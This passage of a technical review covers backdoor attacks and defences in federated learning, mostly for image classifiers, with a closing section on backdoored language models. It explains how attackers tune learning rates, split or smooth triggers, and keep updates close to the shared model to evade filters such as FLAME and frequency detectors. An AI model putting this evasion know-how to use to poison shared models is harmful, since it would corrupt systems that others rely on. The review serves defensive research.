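Defenders can also judge a client by the model it sends, whatever happened on the device. The obvious way is to compare clients' weights, but an attacker can imitate honest weights, sometimes by changing only its learning rate. In *BackdoorIndicator*, Li and Dai tested one such defense, FLAME, on CIFAR-10 with very uneven data (α = 0.2) and one attacker. Honest clients used a learning rate of 0.05. When the attacker used 0.055, FLAME caught every poisoned update. When it used 0.025, FLAME caught 1.6% of them and wrongly flagged 44% of the honest updates, and the backdoor worked on 88% of triggered images.

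CrowdGuard therefore compares how models behave on real images. Since the server has none, it sends every client's model to the other clients for inspection. Sharing the models would normally let recipients extract information about the training data, so the inspection runs in an enclave on each client. The enclave feeds the client's images through all the models and records every layer's outputs. It then measures how far each model has moved from the previous shared model, relative to the client's own new model. If statistical tests find a group that stands out, the client votes to exclude it and repeats the tests on the rest.

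The enclaves in this design keep the models secret but are not meant to make the votes honest. Rieger and colleagues expect malicious clients to feed in false data and obtain false votes, so the server groups similar votes, keeps the larger group, and adopts the most common vote in it. In a round with 20 clients, 9 of them malicious, CrowdGuard identified every model correctly. The backdoor worked on 80% of triggered inputs without a defence and on none with CrowdGuard, while clean accuracy was the same as without an attack. The defence adds a great deal of traffic, because 20 clients that each inspect 19 other models need 380 more transfers in a round.

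BackdoorIndicator works without enclaves or help from the clients. It uses an effect that Li and Dai found when they planted two backdoors in a model one after the other. The first backdoor normally fades once the attacker stops training it, but a second one with the same target class helps preserve it. The effect was barely visible until they corrected for a shift in the network's batch normalisation statistics, the running averages it uses to rescale its internal values.

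The server uses this by planting a harmless backdoor of its own. Before each round, it trains the shared model to recognise some images unrelated to the clients' task, then sends it out. When the clients return their models, the server measures how well each one still recognises these images. If a model still recognises them unusually well, its client has probably planted a backdoor, so the server leaves that model out of the average. Li and Dai report that this method worked better than five earlier detection methods on three image datasets. *Coward* (2025) also has the server plant a test task in the model.

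### What the alternatives take for granted

CrowdGuard requires malicious clients to be a minority both among all clients and in every round. Random sampling can break the second condition even when the first holds. If a server draws 10 clients at random from a very large population of which 20% are malicious, at least half of the 10 will be malicious in about 3% of rounds, or roughly 7 rounds out of 200. If 40% of the population is malicious, this happens in about 37% of rounds. One such round could be enough to plant a backdoor by model replacement. Larger rounds reduce the risk. With 50 clients per round, the share of such rounds falls to almost zero for the first population and about 10% for the second.

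The hardening methods have no fixed limit of this kind, but they need enough honest clients in each round to counteract the attackers, and those clients need suitable images and time to search for triggers. FLIP's main tests guaranteed 6 honest clients out of 10 in every round, which random selection would not. All three methods penalise large masks, so they search for small triggers. They would probably have more difficulty reconstructing a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, or an ordinary object such as a purple car.

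BackdoorIndicator sets no limit on the number of malicious clients, but it conflicts with secure aggregation. CrowdGuard avoids that conflict by running the server's part in an enclave too, so it depends on the same hardware assumptions as screening in a TEE. FedBAP assumes an honest server.

Honest clients with contaminated data create a different problem. Suppose most hospitals buy images from the same supplier, and someone has added triggers to them. Most of the updates will then contain the backdoor. CrowdGuard treats the typical model as clean, so it could vote out the few hospitals that bought their images elsewhere. A check on each hospital's own images doesn't depend on what most hospitals hold.

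## Whether blurring or relabelling repairs a suspected sample

The simplest thing a client can do with suspicious images in its own data is delete them before training. FL-PBM also blurs some images, while the federated filters of Hou and colleagues use blurring and relabelling instead of deletion. A dirty-label sample contains both a trigger and a false label, and blurring can remove the trigger but can't correct the label.

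### One stop sign, three treatments

In the BadNets experiments, some training images show a stop sign with a yellow square near the bottom and carry the false label "speed limit". If a client deletes one of these images, the model learns nothing from it. The client loses a photograph, but training on it with that label would have harmed the model.

Suppose instead that the client blurs the square and keeps the label. If the blur removes the square completely, the image shows an ordinary stop sign labelled "speed limit". This is label noise, and it pushes the model towards confusing the two signs even when no trigger is present. If the blur leaves a smudge in the same place on 30 such images, the smudge could itself become a trigger, because it distinguishes these stop signs from the correctly labelled ones.

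A weakened trigger can also be enough to plant the backdoor in the first place, as Chen, Liu and colleagues showed with faint sunglasses. The comparison is loose because blurring changes a pattern's shape as well as its visibility, but it suggests that making a trigger hard to see isn't enough to repair a sample.

The third treatment is to blur the square and change the label to "stop". If the square disappears, the client has a usable photograph. If the square survives, the image becomes a counter-example that trains the model to classify a stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign. FLIP uses the same effect by having honest clients train on reconstructed triggers with correct labels.

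| Treatment | If the square disappears | If the square survives |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | One image fewer | One image fewer |
| Blur, keep "speed limit" | Label noise | The poison may still work |
| Blur, relabel as "stop" | Usable image | Counter-example |

Counter-examples also help against samples that the detector missed. Suppose it finds 24 of 30 triggered stop signs. If the client deletes those 24, the remaining 6 all have the label "speed limit", so the square still predicts that label perfectly. If the client relabels the 24 and leaves the squares sharp, 80% of its stop signs with a square have the correct label. Blurring would weaken this effect, because the model could learn to treat sharp and blurred squares differently. A client that knows the correct label might therefore do better not to blur.

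Relabelling doesn't repair clean-label samples, because their labels are already correct. If an attacker adds a faint wave pattern to an image of a speed-limit sign, a rule that relabels every flagged image makes the correct label wrong. Blurring the image and keeping its label works well if the blur removes the wave. Otherwise the poison works as before, because the correct label is also the attacker's target class. A client that doesn't know which attack it faces can't tell whether to change the label or keep it.

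### Who chooses the new label

Hou and colleagues call their treatment "blur-label-flipping" and report that the victim's local model then reaches an accuracy of "up to 88%" on suspicious samples. The client does the blurring and flipping, according to *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Neither that paper's description nor the abstract by Hou and colleagues explains how the client chooses the new label. There is only one alternative when the task has two classes, but a random choice among the nine alternatives in a ten-class task would be right about 11% of the time.

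The server can't see the image, so the corrected label has to come from a person or a program on the client. A hospital could ask a doctor to check a few dozen flagged scans. A phone's owner is less likely to check flagged images, and an attacker who follows the protocol but supplied the false labels can't be relied on to correct them.

The current shared model is the obvious program for relabelling the blurred image. If the blur has removed the trigger, even a backdoored model will usually classify the image correctly as a stop sign. But if the trigger survives, a backdoored model will classify it as a speed limit sign, and the false label will stay. The method would therefore produce very few counter-examples, which are images that contain the trigger but have the correct label. Those labels need to come from a source that the attack has not affected, such as a person or a model trained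 earlier on clean data. In the first rounds, the shared model may not have a backdoor yet, but it also makes many ordinary mistakes.

The 88% is difficult to interpret without a baseline. Hou and colleagues tested their filters on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and the abstract doesn't link the figure to either. For digits, where even simple networks reach about 99%, it would mean much of the damage remained. For CIFAR-10, where several of the undefended federated models described earlier are about 80% accurate on clean images, it could mean the repair was almost complete. "Up to" also means that other settings gave lower results.

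The figure also does not show that relabelling is better than deletion. A model that never trains on triggered samples usually classifies triggered images correctly too, as Tran and colleagues found when they deleted suspicious images and retrained. Showing a benefit from relabelling would require training one model with the flagged samples relabelled and another with the same samples deleted.

### How FL-PBM blurs

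In FL-PBM, Wehbi and colleagues blur images that the client keeps, not the ones it removes. The removed images only show the client where to blur. After dropping the smaller cluster in a class, the client applies principal component analysis to the pixels of the dropped images and takes the first component, $PC_1$, the direction in which these images differ most. Each pixel $(h,w)$ has one value per colour channel $c$ in this component. The client combines the channels and rescales the result to run from 0 to 1:

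$$r(h,w)=\sqrt{\sum_c PC_1(c,h,w)^2}, \qquad S(h,w)=\frac{r(h,w)-\min r}{\max r-\min r+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. High values in the saliency map $S$ are supposed to mark the trigger. Thresholding $S$ at $\tau$ gives a mask $M$, which is 1 where $S(h,w)\ge\tau$ and 0 elsewhere.

The client then selects a fixed share of the retained images, those closest to the centre $\mu_{\text{mal}}$ of the removed cluster. For each selected image $p$ with coordinates $z_p$, it computes the distance, a closeness score and a blur strength:

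$$d_p=\|z_p-\mu_{\text{mal}}\|, \qquad \delta_p=1-\frac{d_p}{\max_i d_i}, \qquad \sigma_p=\sigma_{\min}+\delta_p(\sigma_{\max}-\sigma_{\min})$$

Suppose an image is at distance 2 and the farthest selected image is at distance 8. The closeness is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. If strengths run from 1 to 5, the blur strength is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4. The farthest image has a closeness of 0 and gets the weakest blur, 1. Finally, the client replaces only the pixels inside the mask:

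$$I'=(1-M)\,I+M\,(G_{\sigma_p}\star I)$$

Here $G_{\sigma_p}\star I$ is the image $I$ after a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels, and $\sigma_p$ sets how far the averaging extends.

The blur's strength strongly affects how much of a small trigger survives, such as the 5-pixel-sided triangle in the traffic-sign tests. Ignoring effects at the image border, a blur of strength 1 leaves about 85% of the triangle's contrast near its centre, and a blur of strength 4 leaves about 14%. Wehbi and colleagues do not report the range of strengths they used, the threshold $\tau$ or the share of images they blurred.

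The mask may also miss the trigger, which is a larger problem. Wehbi and colleagues expect the first component to reveal the triangle because the removed images share it. But a pattern that is the same on every image adds nothing to the components, as with the benign trigger. Their triangle is half transparent, which halves the differences between images in the pixels under it. If every removed image has the triangle, the map should be weaker there than it would be without a trigger, and the mask might cover the sign's outline or the background instead. The triangle would stand out more if the removed cluster contained both triggered and clean images. Wehbi and colleagues don't report how often the mask covers the triangle.

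FL-PBM doesn't change labels, even with a perfect mask. If the clustering misses a triggered stop sign, the sign stays in the "speed limit" class after blurring. If triggered images form the majority of a class, the client removes the clean images and builds the mask from them.

No test of FL-PBM separates the effect of blurring from that of deletion, which may account for nearly all of the protection. FL-PBM's low attack success rates are therefore not evidence that blurring works. The 88% from Hou and colleagues likewise reflects blurring and relabelling together. Direct evidence on image repair comes mainly from research outside federated learning.

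### Repairing images when the model is in use

Most of that research cleans an image just before a finished model classifies it. An early example, *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019), is designed for systems that can't simply refuse to classify an input, such as a self-driving car reading a sign. It uses GradCAM to find the region that contributes most to the model's decision and covers that region with a box of neutral colour. A generative network, trained to fill in missing parts of clean images, then paints over the box. This step is needed because removing the region without restoring it reduced performance by as much as 10%.

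On four datasets, the attack success rate fell from 100% to at most 0.25%. The system doesn't try to detect triggers first, so it also alters every clean image. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.7 points on German traffic signs, 1.4 on Belgian signs, 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on faces. The system was less effective against a backdoor that responds to the trigger only on certain people's faces, reducing the attack success rate from 98% to 15%.

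The repaired images could also help with the labelling problem, because the backdoored models' predictions on them could serve as new labels. After the repair, these models classified triggered images with 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 97% on traffic signs. However, GradCAM can find the trigger only because the model already reacts to it, and a client in an early round has no such model.

Other methods change the whole image. Zero-shot image purification (ZIP), from 2023, blurs the image and converts it to grey, then restores the lost content with a pre-trained diffusion model, a kind of image generator. According to *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026), SampDetox adds light noise to hide faint triggers, adds stronger noise where it finds visible ones, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. ShrinkPad shrinks the image and fills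 the space around it.

*Lite-BD* (2026) compares all three on CIFAR-10 with its own series of image transformations. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then the accuracy on triggered images, both in per cent. The Lite-BD column covers one of the method's two versions. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 99.9% of the time.

| Trigger | ShrinkPad | ZIP | SampDetox | Lite-BD |
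|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 49.5 / 38.6 | 100.0 / 2.2 | 98.8 / 3.4 | 2.4 / 91.1 |
| Blended picture | 29.9 / 35.0 | 6.4 / 72.4 | 6.3 / 64.8 | 2.3 / 83.8 |
| Slight warping of the image | 59.2 / 39.5 | 5.4 / 82.7 | 5.4 / 73.7 | 5.2 / 87.7 |
| Wave pattern, clean label | 0.1 / 36.1 | 92.0 / 7.9 | 30.7 / 30.9 | 35.6 / 42.8 |
| Second clean-label attack | 2.5 / 36.4 | 100.0 / 2.2 | 93.8 / 8.4 | 0.0 / 87.9 |
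| Accuracy on clean images (range) | 55.6–74.2 | 87.1–88.6 | 76.3–79.4 | 86.5–88.9 |

ZIP works well against the blended picture but does nothing against the patch. *BDFirewall* (2025) attributes ZIP's failures to treating the whole image the same way for every trigger. Blurring only a suspicious region avoids this problem, but the client has to find the region first, and a trigger that covers the whole picture leaves no separate region to find.

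The figures also show that a defence can disable a trigger without restoring the image. ShrinkPad reduced the wave attack's success rate to 0.1%, but the model classified only 36% of those images correctly. A client that relabelled the images with the model's answers would mislabel almost two thirds of them. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so the exact figures need some caution.

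The word "blur" covers quite different operations in these studies. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* uses a version that mixes the blurred image with the original:

$$x'=(1-s)\,x+s\,\text{Blur}(x,r), \qquad r=0.06\,s\,\min(H,W)$$

where $s$ is the intensity and $H$ and $W$ are the image's height and width. At $s = 0.5$, an image of 224 × 224 pixels gets a blur radius of 6.7 pixels, but a trigger keeps at least half its contrast because half of the original remains. FL-PBM keeps none of the original inside its mask.

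These results also may not carry over to training data for a more basic reason. *基于联邦学习的后门攻击与防御算法综述* (刘, 2024), a Chinese survey of backdoors in federated learning, describes the finding that a small change in a fixed trigger's appearance or position can sharply weaken an attack. In that case, a finished model has learned one version of the trigger and the defender shows it another. If a client makes the change before training, the model learns the altered version instead, so shrinking every image would teach it a smaller trigger.

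### The cost of false alarms

With the detector from the earlier example (99% detection, 1% false alarms), a client with 1,000 samples can expect roughly these flags:

| Triggered samples | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 49.5 | 9.5 | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 33% |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, the client loses ten good images if it deletes the suspected samples. Blurring leaves ten slightly damaged images with correct labels, which probably does less harm. A rule that always changes the label creates ten false labels in a dataset that had no errors. If the current model chooses the labels and classifies 90% of the blurred images correctly, about one of the ten labels will be wrong.

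Most clients may have no triggered samples. If 10 of 100 clients have 50 triggered samples each and the rest have none, the detector raises about 1,490 alarms, of which only 495 (33%) are correct. On the 10 contaminated clients, 84% of the alarms are correct.

For dirty-label attacks, there is a simple break-even point. Assume that relabelling always gives triggered samples their true label and always gives clean samples a false one. It then corrects more labels than it spoils only if

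$$\pi d>(1-\pi)f, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi>\frac{f}{d+f}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of triggered samples, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. With the rates above, the threshold is 0.01/(0.99 + 0.01), or 1%. A client with fewer than 10 triggered samples in 1,000 would make its labels worse overall. It might accept this to stop a backdoor, but deletion would remove the same triggered samples without creating any false labels.

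### Rare classes and small details

Deletion does the most harm to rare classes. If a client has eight photographs of an unusual sign and the detector wrongly flags four, deletion leaves only four for the model to learn from. Blurring keeps all eight, but it may remove the detail that identifies the sign. A stop sign with a blurred corner is still recognisable as an octagon, but a 30 km/h sign may differ from an 80 km/h sign by only a few pixels in one digit. If the client blurs that digit and keeps the labels, it trains on two almost identical images with different labels. In a medical scan, the blurred detail could be a small tumour.

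Stronger repair has a similar drawback. *Mask and Restore* (2023) found that strong blurring or heavy shrinking is more likely to disable a trigger but lowers accuracy on clean images. It also tested DiffPure, which regenerates the image with a diffusion model, and suggests that accuracy on faces was low because this altered fine features. DiffPure was so slow that the comparison used only 500 test images, and that slowness makes it unattractive for a phone that has to screen its data before training. The paper's own method finds the likely trigger and restores only that area.

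Februus has a different weakness on clean images, where the region that contributes most to the decision is often the part that identifies the object, such as the number on a speed-limit sign. The generator has to reconstruct that part from the rest of the image, which may explain why traffic signs lost more accuracy than the other images. The federated filters explain the output of a trigger detector instead, which should be safer because the highlighted region is whatever resembled a trigger. If that is a date stamp, blurring it hardly affects classification.

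### Training against a suspected sample

A client can also use a suspected sample without repairing it. Yang, Zheng and colleagues keep the image and its label, but adjust the model's weights to increase the loss on that sample, where normal training would reduce it. This makes the model worse at predicting that label and breaks the link between the trigger and the target class. The client does not need to know the correct label or where the trigger is.

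Like FilterFL, the method finds triggered samples by relying on the fact that models learn backdoors quickly. These samples should therefore have a low loss early in training, although one sentence in the paper describes selecting the samples with the largest loss. Afterwards, the client repairs the model's accuracy through self-distillation, training the network on its own internal attention maps.

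*Edge-Cloud Collaborative Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* reports separate results for these two steps on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, in per cent.

| Attack | No defence | Unlearning | Unlearning and self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 82.2 | 0 / 78.3 | 0 / 82.0 |
| False labels | 99.3 / 74.4 | 6.3 / 58.9 | 6.3 / 80.2 |
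| Clean labels | 81.7 / 88.4 | 8.8 / 55.3 | 11.0 / 79.9 |
| Scaled-up malicious updates | 99.6 / 81.9 | 2.7 / 50.3 | 5.4 / 81.3 |

Unlearning also works against clean-label attacks, where relabelling has nothing to correct. It badly damages the model's accuracy, but self-distillation then restores most of it. The loss of 3.9 points without an attack probably reflects false alarms, since every sample the client unlearned was clean. Oddly, the undefended model is more accurate under the clean-label attack than without any attack. Yang, Zheng and colleagues did not compare unlearning with deleting the same samples.

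## Whether detectors recognise triggers they were not trained on

A client can only delete or repair the triggered images that its check flags. Attackers can easily invent new triggers, so a check that finds only triggers it was trained on soon stops being useful.

### Three degrees of novelty

Suppose the server trained a patch detector on stop signs with a yellow square near the bottom. An attacker's smallest change would be to move or shrink the square. The detector should still recognise the square if its training examples varied in position and size, but may fail if every square was in the same place. A statistical check doesn't rely on a stored pattern, so moving the square hardly affects it, although a smaller square produces a weaker signal.

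For a detector trained on yellow square stickers, a flower sticker is a new trigger of a known kind. The detector will recognise the flower if it learned a feature that all stickers share, such as sharp edges, but will miss it if it learned to detect yellow. A statistical check works with any sticker as long as the triggered images form a group.

A detector may miss new kinds of trigger, such as sunglasses or a pattern that changes from image to image, if they have nothing in common with the triggers it was trained on. A statistical check can still flag a stop sign labelled as a speed-limit sign, because it differs from the other images with that label. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, so the check fails unless the trigger itself sets them apart.

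The trigger in the training data can also differ from the one in the attack, as the faint sunglasses in the face experiments showed. *Lilith* (2026) concludes from other attacks that a backdoor does not need an exact visual copy of its trigger. A server that collects triggers from attacks on finished models may therefore train its detectors on patterns that differ from those in the clients' data.

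### A detector trained on synthetic triggers

The best evidence that detectors can generalise comes from Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. Their detector works on an image's frequencies, which it gets from the discrete cosine transform:

$$D_{k_x,k_y}=w(k_x)\,w(k_y)\sum_{x=0}^{N_1-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N_2-1} g_{x,y}\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N_1}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)k_x\right]\cos\!\left[\frac{\pi}{N_2}\left(y+\tfrac12\right)k_y\right]$$

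Here $g_{x,y}$ is the brightness of a pixel in an image of $N_1 \times N_2$ pixels, and $w$ is a scaling factor. Each value $D$ measures how strongly the image contains a particular wave pattern, and larger $k$ means finer waves. Photographs consist mostly of coarse waves because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. The sharp edges of a pasted patch add fine waves. Blending two unrelated pictures also makes neighbouring pixels differ more.

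Zeng and colleagues trained a detector without using real triggers. They altered clean images by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow or a faint copy of another image, varying the details at random, and trained the detector to tell these images from unaltered ones. They then tested it on published triggers, using test sets in which half the images were clean and half had triggers.

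The table gives the percentage of triggered images found. The false-alarm rates in the last row follow from the published accuracy and detection rates.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10, raw pixels | CIFAR-10, frequencies | GTSRB, frequencies | GTSRB, detector trained on CIFAR-10 | The same, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 1.4 | 90.5 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 96.0 |
| Watermark | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
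| Trojan square | 12.6 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Pasted natural image | 10.2 | 99.6 | 95.0 | 98.8 | 97.1 |
| Blended picture | 30.9 | 96.3 | 99.4 | 96.2 | 45.7 |
| Faint noise over the image | 56.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Hidden trigger on few pixels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| *False alarms on clean images* | 1.9 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 63.2 | about 17 |

When the detector trained and ran on the same dataset, its average detection rate was 98.5%, including tests on PubFig, a set of photographs of public figures. A detector that had the same kind of training data but used raw pixels found only 26% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images on average, so most of the improvement came from converting the images to frequencies.

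Most of these tests cover new triggers of known kinds. Zeng and colleagues chose their five alterations because they resemble the way attackers insert triggers, and a random white rectangle is close to a white square. The PubFig tests also included less familiar triggers, which were facial features, such as smiles, generated by a generative adversarial network. The detector found all of these. Such networks leave fine-grained traces when they enlarge a compact description into a full picture.

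### Unfamiliar clean images

The last two columns of the table are the closest to how a detector library would be used, since a server usually has to train on public images that differ from its clients' data. The detector trained on CIFAR-10 found almost every trigger on the German traffic signs, but it also flagged 63% of the clean signs. At that rate, a client with 570 clean images and 30 triggered ones would get about 360 false alarms.

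Zeng and colleagues reduced the false alarms to about 17% by tuning the detector on 100 clean traffic signs and altered copies of them. The tuning also cut the detection rate for blended pictures from 96% to 46%. On a set of Chinese traffic signs, the same tuning reduced false alarms from 76% to 25%, and the detector still found 92% of the blended pictures. Zeng and colleagues think CIFAR-10 and the German signs were too different.

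Tuning is also harder for a contaminated client than for the user Zeng and colleagues assumed, who has 100 clean images. If the client with 30 triggered images out of 600 picks 100 at random, about 5 of them will contain the trigger. Tuning on these images would then train the detector to treat the trigger as harmless.

### Triggers without sharp edges

A detector that relies on high-frequency components should miss a trigger that has none. Zeng and colleagues tested this with smooth patterns, which they made by filtering ordinary triggers and by searching for a smooth pattern that works well as a backdoor. The pattern from the search had an attack success rate of 97% on CIFAR-10. Because it is designed to evade frequency checks, it is a harder test than a trigger that is merely new.

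A detector tuned on one filtered pattern recognised that pattern with 96% accuracy but failed on other filtered patterns and on the one from the search. When tuned on the pattern from the search, the detector recognised it with 82% accuracy and also found 89% of images with filtered patterns that it had not trained on. Zeng and colleagues explain that images with the searched pattern lay closest to clean ones in the detector's last layer, so a boundary that separates them also separates the easier cases. For a detector library, training on a few triggers that are hard to detect may be more useful than training on many easy ones.

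The effect on the backdoor was less encouraging. Rejecting suspicious images at test time with the tuned detector cut the attack success rate from 97% to 19.7%, so about a fifth of the triggered images must have passed. Also removing suspicious images from the training set lowered the rate only to 18.0%. If that figure also includes the test-time rejections, the backdoor itself still worked on almost 90% of triggered images. A tenth of the training set was poisoned, so missing a fifth of those images would leave about 2% of the set poisoned, which is more than enough for a backdoor.

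### What a certificate guarantees

Another way to prepare for unknown triggers is to prove which ones a detector must find. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) describes the Certified Backdoor Detector, which does this for finished models. Attackers usually want a trigger that changes the image only slightly and still works when the image is noisy, and the detector relies on both properties. With such a trigger, each clean image lies close to its triggered version, so random noise pushes many clean images into the target class.

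The detector takes one correctly classified image $x_k$ from each of the $K$ classes and adds random noise to it 1,024 times. It records the share $p_j(x_k)$ of noisy copies that the model assigns to class $j$, and computes

$$s=\max_j \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_j(x_k)$$

With four classes, if the noise never changes the model's answer, each class gets a quarter of the copies and the score is 0.25. If 60% of the copies from three classes move to the fourth, and the fourth keeps all its own, the score is (3 × 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.70. To set a threshold, the defender trains up to 100 small-scale clean models and raises an alarm if the inspected model scores higher than about 95% of them. An optional setting ignores a few unusually high scores among the clean models, which lowers the threshold.

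Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector will catch an attack if

$$\Delta<\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi)-\Phi^{-1}(s^*)\right)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the chosen images, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $s^*$ is the threshold. $\pi$ is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that still reach the target class, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 1$, $\pi = 0.95$ and $s^* = 0.5$, the guarantee covers triggers with $\Delta$ below about 1.64. It does not cover a 5 × 5 colour patch that changes every value by half its range, which has a $\Delta$ of about 4.3.

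The main test used random patterns with a Δ of at most 0.75. A Δ of 0.75 spread evenly over a 32 × 32-pixel colour image changes each value by about 1.4% of its range. The table gives the percentage of backdoored models that the detector found, followed by the percentage that the guarantee covered.

| Trigger | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern, Δ ≤ 0.75 | 100 / 98 | 98 / 98 |
| Chessboard pattern | 95 / 85 | 100 / 100 |
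| Square patch | 90 / 15 | 75 / 25 |
| Blended picture | 95 / 35 | 60 / 40 |

The detector found most of the square patches, but the guarantee covers few of them because they change the image too much. The detector raised no false alarms on GTSRB. On CIFAR-10, it wrongly flagged 6% of clean models in the test with random patterns and 25% in the tests with the other three triggers. Switching off the optional setting removed the false alarms on CIFAR-10, but the detector then found only 50% of the models with square patches and 45% of those with blended pictures.

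A defender cannot use the guarantee to certify that a particular model is clean, because that would require knowing Δ and π for a trigger that nobody has found. Xiang and colleagues also leave out attacks with several triggers or target classes. WaNet, which applies the same slight warp to every image but changes each image's pixels differently, was neither detectable nor certifiable. However, adding noise to the inputs and taking a majority vote quickly disabled it.

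The guarantee also does not apply to training images, since it describes how a model behaves after it has learned a backdoor. STRIP applies a similar idea to single inputs. According to *DeBackdoor* (2025), STRIP looks for patterns that are abnormally robust to perturbations. But STRIP also needs a trained model, so a client cannot use it before the first round.

A detector library can still set its threshold by the same method, using clean images instead of clean models. But those images must resemble the client's, as Zeng and colleagues' false alarms on traffic signs show.

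### Triggers that belong in the picture

Semantic triggers violate the assumption that a trigger is foreign to the data. *DeBackdoor* gives the example of a model that misclassifies any ram in a green meadow but recognises all other rams. An honest client may have many correctly labelled photographs of rams in meadows, which differ from the attacker's only in their labels. A detector trained to find meadows would flag all of the honest client's photographs too.

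*Beyond Corner Patches* measured how well such triggers survive in federated learning. All eight clients took part in every round, and two were malicious. In the first task, the model classified hair colour, and the attackers tried to make it label people with sunglasses as "black hair". In the second, the trigger was a small blue cap above a stop sign. The study compared ordinary training on the triggered images with an adapted version, called SABLE, that keeps the malicious update close to the shared model. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

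| Defence | Hair colour, ordinary | Hair colour, SABLE | Traffic signs, ordinary | Traffic signs, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100.0 |
| Trimmed Mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| MultiKrum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

These defences filter or combine the clients' updates rather than checking images, so the results cannot show whether input screening would miss the sunglasses. They also don't show that sunglasses are harder to stop than a patch, because both attacks used semantic triggers. FilterFL worked poorly in the traffic-sign test even without malicious clients, reaching only 79% clean accuracy compared with 97% for plain averaging. This weakens the contrast between its bad result under attack and the 0.14% that its designers reported for their own attacks.

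In a plot of the network's last-layer features, most triggered faces fell among the target-class faces under SABLE but were more scattered under ordinary training. Activation clustering depends on these two groups being separate, so it would probably do worse against SABLE.

A frequency detector might do better, because the attackers added the sunglasses with a generative image editor, and Zeng and colleagues easily found features produced by an older kind of generator. Whether this editor leaves similar traces is unknown. A photograph of a person actually wearing sunglasses would not have these traces.

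### Pieces of a trigger

Distributed triggers break the assumption that the training data contains the complete pattern. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of attacks by several coordinated clients and carried out 875 training runs. In the CIFAR-10 runs, the complete trigger was four bars, each six pixels wide and one pixel high. An attacker who uses one bar changes six of the 1,024 pixels in an image, which a detector trained on larger patches could easily miss.

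Lian and colleagues found that models subjected to these attacks mostly learn several separate triggers, not the complete trigger as is usually assumed. The best single piece achieved a median of 86% of the complete trigger's success rate. In models trained on the complete trigger, a single piece reached only 19%. No model needed all four pieces. A check on finished models or test inputs therefore has to recognise each piece, but none of 15 papers that tested this type of attack reported results for single pieces.

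The position of the pieces also matters. When Lian and colleagues moved the four bars from one corner of the image to all four corners, the split trigger lasted longer in the model than the complete one. After Neural Cleanse tried to reconstruct and remove the trigger, the split version still worked on 58% of images, compared with 35% for the complete one. A detector trained only on patches in one corner might also do worse when the same bars are spread across all four.

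These experiments tested defences applied to updates, and repairs applied to finished models. Among the 19 studies, Lian and colleagues list one that tested STRIP and another that tested "AC", which probably means activation clustering. A frequency detector might find a thin bar because of its sharp edges, but neither Zeng's team nor Lian's tested that.

### Triggers that change with the image

Sample-specific triggers break the assumption that triggered images share a pattern. In *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020), a generator produces a different pattern for each image. The attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on all three datasets. When an image had a pattern generated for another image, the model still classified it correctly 88% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 97% on GTSRB. A detector that has memorised one pattern is therefore of little use against others. A statistical check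 could still find the false labels, as in any dirty-label attack.

*MITDBA* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2024) introduced changing triggers to federated learning and reports that they got past existing defences, most of which assume that all malicious clients use the same trigger. The defence it proposes looks for statistical traces in the clients' models and removes suspicious clients, so it provides no evidence about checks on images.

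*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* and *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) both included defences that act at test time. The second paper tested two methods, Scale-up and IBD-PSC, that decide whether a given input contains a trigger. Both methods worked against three older attacks but could not detect images from the paper's own attack, Grond. This is direct evidence that an input check can work on several triggers and fail on another, but it comes from centralised training and models that had already been trained. None of the studies of semantic, distributed or changing triggers described here measured how well a client could find images containing triggers before training on them.

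### Text

*How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) calls for "lightweight yet effective screening methods" for text. These methods would filter clients' updates rather than check training sentences, but the paper's results show how much the kind of trigger matters in text as well.

Kim and colleagues trained two language models with 100 clients, ten of them in each round. One model, GPT-2, predicted the next word in texts by Shakespeare. The filters MultiKrum and FLAME held the attack success rate at 0% when the trigger was a rare word, but with either filter it rose to about 70% in fewer than ten rounds when the trigger consisted of whole sentences. Kim and colleagues think that updates from sentence triggers resemble those from honest clients too closely for the filters to tell them apart.

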